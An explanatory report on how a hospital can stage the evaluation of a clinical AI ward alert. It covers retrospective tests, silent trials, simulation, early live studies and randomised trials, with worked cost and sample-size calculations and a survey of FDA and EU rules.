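The hospital can test its ward alert in five ways, and a bad enough result in any of them is a reason not to use the alert. It makes sense to begin with the tests that cost little and can't hurt anyone, and to involve real patients only after the alert has passed those tests.

| Test | Question | Result that should stop the alert |
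|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Does the alert find patients whom staff missed? | Fewer than 6 such patients per 1,000 |
| Silent trial | Does it still find them on live data? | Fewer than 6 per 1,000, or far more alerts than staff could answer |
| Prospective simulation | What do nurses do when it is right, and when it is wrong? | They act on under 70% of the important alerts, or call over 5 percentage points less often when it wrongly fails to fire |
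| Small supervised live study | Can staff use it safely on a real ward? | Serious harm traced to the alert, or too few alerts seen in time |
| Randomised trial | Do patients do better? | Net harm, or no benefit large enough to matter |

These limits follow from the earlier calculations. With the same estimates for staff and treatment, to avoid one harm per 1,000 the alert must find six patients whom staff would miss. The 70% and the five percentage points are the suggested pass marks for the simulation.

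If a tool fails a test, the vendor can correct the fault and the project can continue, but the hospital should then repeat the test on new cases. A tool adjusted until it passes on one set of patients may work well only for those patients.

There is a simple rule for ordering tests when a tool has to pass all of them. If the results are unrelated, the average cost is lowest when the hospital starts with the test that has the smallest ratio of cost to chance of failure. Suppose a silent trial costs $40,000 and 40% of tools fail it, while a simulation costs $60,000 and 30% fail it. The ratios are $100,000 and $200,000, so the silent trial should come first:

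silent trial first: 40,000 + 0.6 × 60,000 = $76,000 on average

simulation first: 60,000 + 0.7 × 40,000 = $88,000 on average

The prices are invented, and a hospital that could stage a simulation in a month but needed a year for a silent trial might reverse the order. But the simulation needs real examples of the tool's mistakes and an estimate of how common they are, which the silent trial would not yet have supplied.

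### From stored data to live data

Accuracy usually falls somewhat when a model moves to a new site. Aziz and colleagues describe a model that detects chronic kidney disease from heart recordings, with an AUROC of 0.885 in internal tests and 0.861 at a community hospital. For a coronary artery disease model, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.83. The hospital should also check how the developer produced the internal figure. If one patient's records are in both the training and test data, the model may recognise the patient instead of the disease. Fazilati and colleagues list designs that guard against inflated results, including keeping all of a patient's records in either the training or the test data, and testing on later periods and other sites.

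A silent trial can reveal much larger drops in performance, because live data may differ from stored data in ways nobody thought to check. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images of swollen kidneys to predict which children will need surgery for a blockage. From August to December 2020, doctors in Toronto treated patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions, which the doctors never saw. The team later compared the predictions with the doctors' decisions to operate.

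| Data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back part of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after correcting the image format | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model classified every kidney as blocked. This gave it perfect sensitivity, so a hospital that set a target only for sensitivity would have passed it.

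Kwong and colleagues suspected that the model was failing because the new patients were younger and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the accuracy. The researchers then retrained the model on both sets of patients and confirmed the repair in a second silent trial with 202 patients. A larger test on the original images would never have exposed the fault, because they were all JPEGs.

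Mistakes in selecting cases can also stay hidden until a silent trial. *DEPLOYR*, a 2023 paper on running models inside a live record system, gives the example of excluding patients based on facts that nobody knows at the time of prediction. If the ward alert's developer had left out everyone who went home within a day, the software would still have to score those patients on a live ward, because nobody can know in advance who they are, and false alarms could rise.

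### Planning a silent trial

Before the trial starts, the hospital should fix the alert's threshold, the definition of deterioration and the trial's length. With 1,000 patients, about 50 will deteriorate, and an estimated sensitivity of 80% will have a margin of error of 11 percentage points. With 2,000 patients, the margin is about eight points. The software should also record when each hidden alert fired, so that the hospital can compare the alerts with staff's response, as in the retrospective test.

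Kwong and colleagues recommend examining more than accuracy at this stage. They checked whether the model worked equally well for boys and girls and on different ultrasound machines, timed how long it took to get a prediction (under a minute), and asked families how they felt about AI in their care.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) also calls for stress tests with unusual inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before staff see any output.

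The hospital also has to decide what happens if a researcher sees a hidden alert for a patient whom staff have overlooked. Saying nothing could seriously harm the patient, but telling the nurse changes the care being studied. One solution is for nobody to look at the alerts until later. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation in which the team reviewed the software's outputs retrospectively and used them to choose settings and prepare the safety documents for deployment.

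Hiding the output also avoids a bias in measuring the model's accuracy. If nurses act on an alert and prevent the deterioration it predicted, the alert can look like a false alarm. Suppose they prevent six of the 40 correctly flagged patients from deteriorating. The records would then show 34 correct alerts out of 135 instead of 40, and the positive predictive value would seem to fall from 30% to 25%. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of this effect, which could lead a hospital to retrain a model that is working.

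El Arab and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after the development stage. Models that performed well on retrospective data often performed worse in prospective or external tests, although one model stayed stable in a silent trial, in which researchers monitored it with its outputs hidden. The review shows that silent trials can catch serious faults, but too few of the studies used them to show how often they do. It also cites Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), who found that researchers define and report silent trials in very different ways and have no formal guidance to follow. A hospital should therefore ask vendors what their silent trials measured.

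### The first live patients

After the simulation, the hospital can let a few nurses use the alert on real patients, for example on two wards with a senior nurse checking every response. Vasey (2022) gives four purposes for this stage: measuring performance at small scale, ensuring safety, studying how people use the system, and preparing for larger trials.

That paper introduced DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting early live studies. A panel of 151 experts agreed on 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI. The opening items, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, cover the intended users, how the system will fit into patients' care, and its potential effect on outcomes. Later items cover errors and harms, how often users agreed with the system, why they departed from it, and how their use changed with experience.

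DECIDE-AI treats the person and the tool as one subject of study. It covers what researchers should report but sets no pass mark. The panel left out users' trust because there is no commonly accepted way to measure it, according to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*.

Researchers do not always report what the guideline asks for. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, a 2025 review, found six eligible studies, which reported a median of 3.5 of the guideline's 17 AI-specific items. None reported the source of the system's errors, which a hospital needs to know to plan for them.

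A small live study can find common problems but can't rule out rare ones. If none of n patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 300 patients without serious harm, the alert could still be seriously harming one patient in 100.

### Why a trial cannot settle everything

A randomised trial gives the best estimate of whether patients benefit, but small effects on rare outcomes require enormous trials. If p₁ is the rate of bad outcomes without the tool and p₂ the rate with it, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

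n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

As in the earlier formula, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the AI Consult trial in Kenya, treatment failed for 2.0% of patients without the tool. From that starting point, the formula gives:

| Treatment failure falls from 2.0% to | Patients needed per group |
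|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,300 |
| 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 1.8% | 73,000 |
| 1.9% | 300,000 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the trial, because the difference is squared.

These numbers hold only if each patient's result is independent of the others. If researchers randomise clinicians, patients who share a clinician tend to have similar results, and the trial needs 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as many patients, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how similar those patients' results are. The Kenyan trial had about 94 patients per clinician. If we assume that ρ is 0.01, the factor is 1.93, so detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% would take about 141,000 patients per group and 3,000 clinicians in all.

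A trial needs fewer patients if it measures an outcome that the alert affects more directly. If the alert raises the share of deteriorating patients for whom nurses call early from 60% to 66%, the hospital needs about 1,000 such patients per group, or 20,000 admissions. But the hospital must then rely on other research to show that early calls help.

Many published trials have made a similar choice. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, covers 86 trials, of which 70 (81%) reported a positive main result. Most of these results concerned diagnostic performance or yield, and many trials took place at a single centre. The high success rate, which journals' preference for positive results may have inflated, is therefore weak evidence that AI improves patients' health.

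Trials are expensive, which is another reason to use the earlier tests to choose which tools to put through one. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends silent trials for this, and estimates from past records of what a different decision policy would have achieved.

### Waiting or going ahead

A trial delays the full use of a tool that may help patients, but without one a hospital could use a harmful tool for years. Suppose a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year believes the alert will either prevent two harms per 1,000 patients or, by distracting staff, cause one. It can use the alert for all patients for five years, or run a two-year trial in which half the patients have it and then keep it only if it works.

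| | If the alert works | If the alert does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Use it at once | 200 harms avoided | 100 harms caused |
| Run a trial first | 160 harms avoided | 20 harms caused |

The trial results in 40 avoidable harms if the alert works and prevents 80 if it doesn't. On these figures, a trial is worthwhile unless the hospital is more than two-thirds sure that the alert works.

This calculation assumes that the trial gives the right answer. One hospital would need over seven years to detect a fall in harm from 2% to 1.8%, even before allowing for clustering, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. Four hospitals of the same size could do it in two years.

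Starting at once and withdrawing the alert if it does harm would work only if the harm were obvious, because one extra case per 1,000 is as hard to detect in ordinary use as in a trial. Hospitals that plan to introduce a tool gradually can at least choose at random which wards get it first, which gives them a fair comparison with little extra delay.

### When to skip a stage

The retrospective test requires so few resources that a hospital should skip it only if suitable records don't exist. A ministry facing a new kind of crisis lacks such records, as does anyone testing a language model on cases whose outcomes may have been in its training data.

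Some tools, such as chatbots, can't have a full silent trial because they produce nothing until a doctor asks a question. An alert, by contrast, runs whether or not anyone looks at it. A hospital can test a chatbot on questions that doctors asked elsewhere, though its own doctors may ask different ones.

A simulation adds little if mistakes are easy to notice and reverse, as with a tool that suggests appointment times. A hospital could also rely on another hospital's simulation if the software, the display and the staff's training were much the same. High accuracy alone is not a reason to skip a simulation.

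A randomised trial may be unnecessary if the expected benefit is saved time, the possible harm is small and staff can easily stop using the tool. If an alert appears only above a certain risk score, the hospital can also make a threshold comparison like Virginia's after deployment, as *DEPLOYR* suggests. The comparison estimates the effect only for patients near the threshold.

If the vendor updates the model, the hospital should repeat the retrospective and silent tests. It also needs a new simulation if the display or the kinds of mistakes the model makes have changed.

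### What researchers do in emergency medicine

Few tools seem to go through the whole sequence. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, classified how 20 studies had evaluated their tools. Eight used live or prospective evaluation, seven relied only on past data, four studied users or their opinions, two assessed a tool after its introduction, and one used simulation. Some studies fell into more than one category.

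The search ended in February 2025, so it missed most recent work on language models. The review also classified studies individually, and a developer may have published a simulation of the same tool elsewhere. Even so, one in 20 is low for a field in which doctors make urgent decisions.

### Rules in the United States

Some medical decision support needs no authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because a 2016 law excludes certain software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The current version, issued on 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January.

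The software has to meet four conditions. According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), it must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must also work with medical information and support a professional's decision. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), it must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation.

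The last condition concerns what clinicians can check and does not require anyone to measure what they do check, which can differ greatly. In Ohio State University's Joint Activity Testing, marking the relevant data on the screen did not significantly reduce the harm from misleading predictions.

The ward alert might not qualify for the exclusion, because nurses have to respond to it quickly. According to an article in the National Law Review, the January revision removed most of the language that automatically ruled out software for time-critical decisions. But the FDA will still consider urgency and the level of automation when it judges whether a professional can review the advice independently.

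If the alert counts as a device, the FDA can ask for evidence, but the guidance on decision support does not specify an order for the tests. On 7 January 2026, the agency also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025, governs federal agencies' own use of AI. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before deployment, including systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The testing must reflect expected real-world outcomes, and agencies must also train operators and provide human oversight. The memorandum does not explicitly require agencies to compare staff decisions with and without the tool. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model is allowed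 to test it by sending it queries and observing the outputs, but this would not show how a caseworker would use them.

### Rules in Europe

European guidance on medical software comes closer to calling for a prospective study. Niemiec reports that under this guidance one "may be required" if the software predicts a patient's future state or affects clinical outcomes or decisions about care. The ward alert does both. However, the guidance is not legally binding and does not specify the kind of study. A silent trial is prospective, so a developer could arguably follow the wording without showing the alert to any nurse.

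The EU's usability rules do more to involve users in testing. Manufacturers have to reduce risks from the way people use a device, and they can show they have done so by following an international standard. The standard calls for a final evaluation of hazardous situations in a simulated or real setting. Niemiec thinks such tests could partly make up for a lack of prospective studies in clinics. But a usability test may show only that nurses can read and dismiss an alert correctly, and a hospital also needs to know whether they dismiss the right alerts.

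The EU's AI Act also covers high-risk systems outside medicine, including some that courts, schools and welfare agencies use. Article 60 allows developers to test many of these systems on real people before putting them on the market. Developers need an approved plan, informed consent in most cases, and a way to reverse or disregard the system's output. A test can normally last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to another six. The Act does not require these tests, and its definition of real-world testing excludes simulated environments.

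Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as education and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. These duties include designing systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI. A developer can address that tendency in the design and the instructions without testing how often users follow wrong advice.
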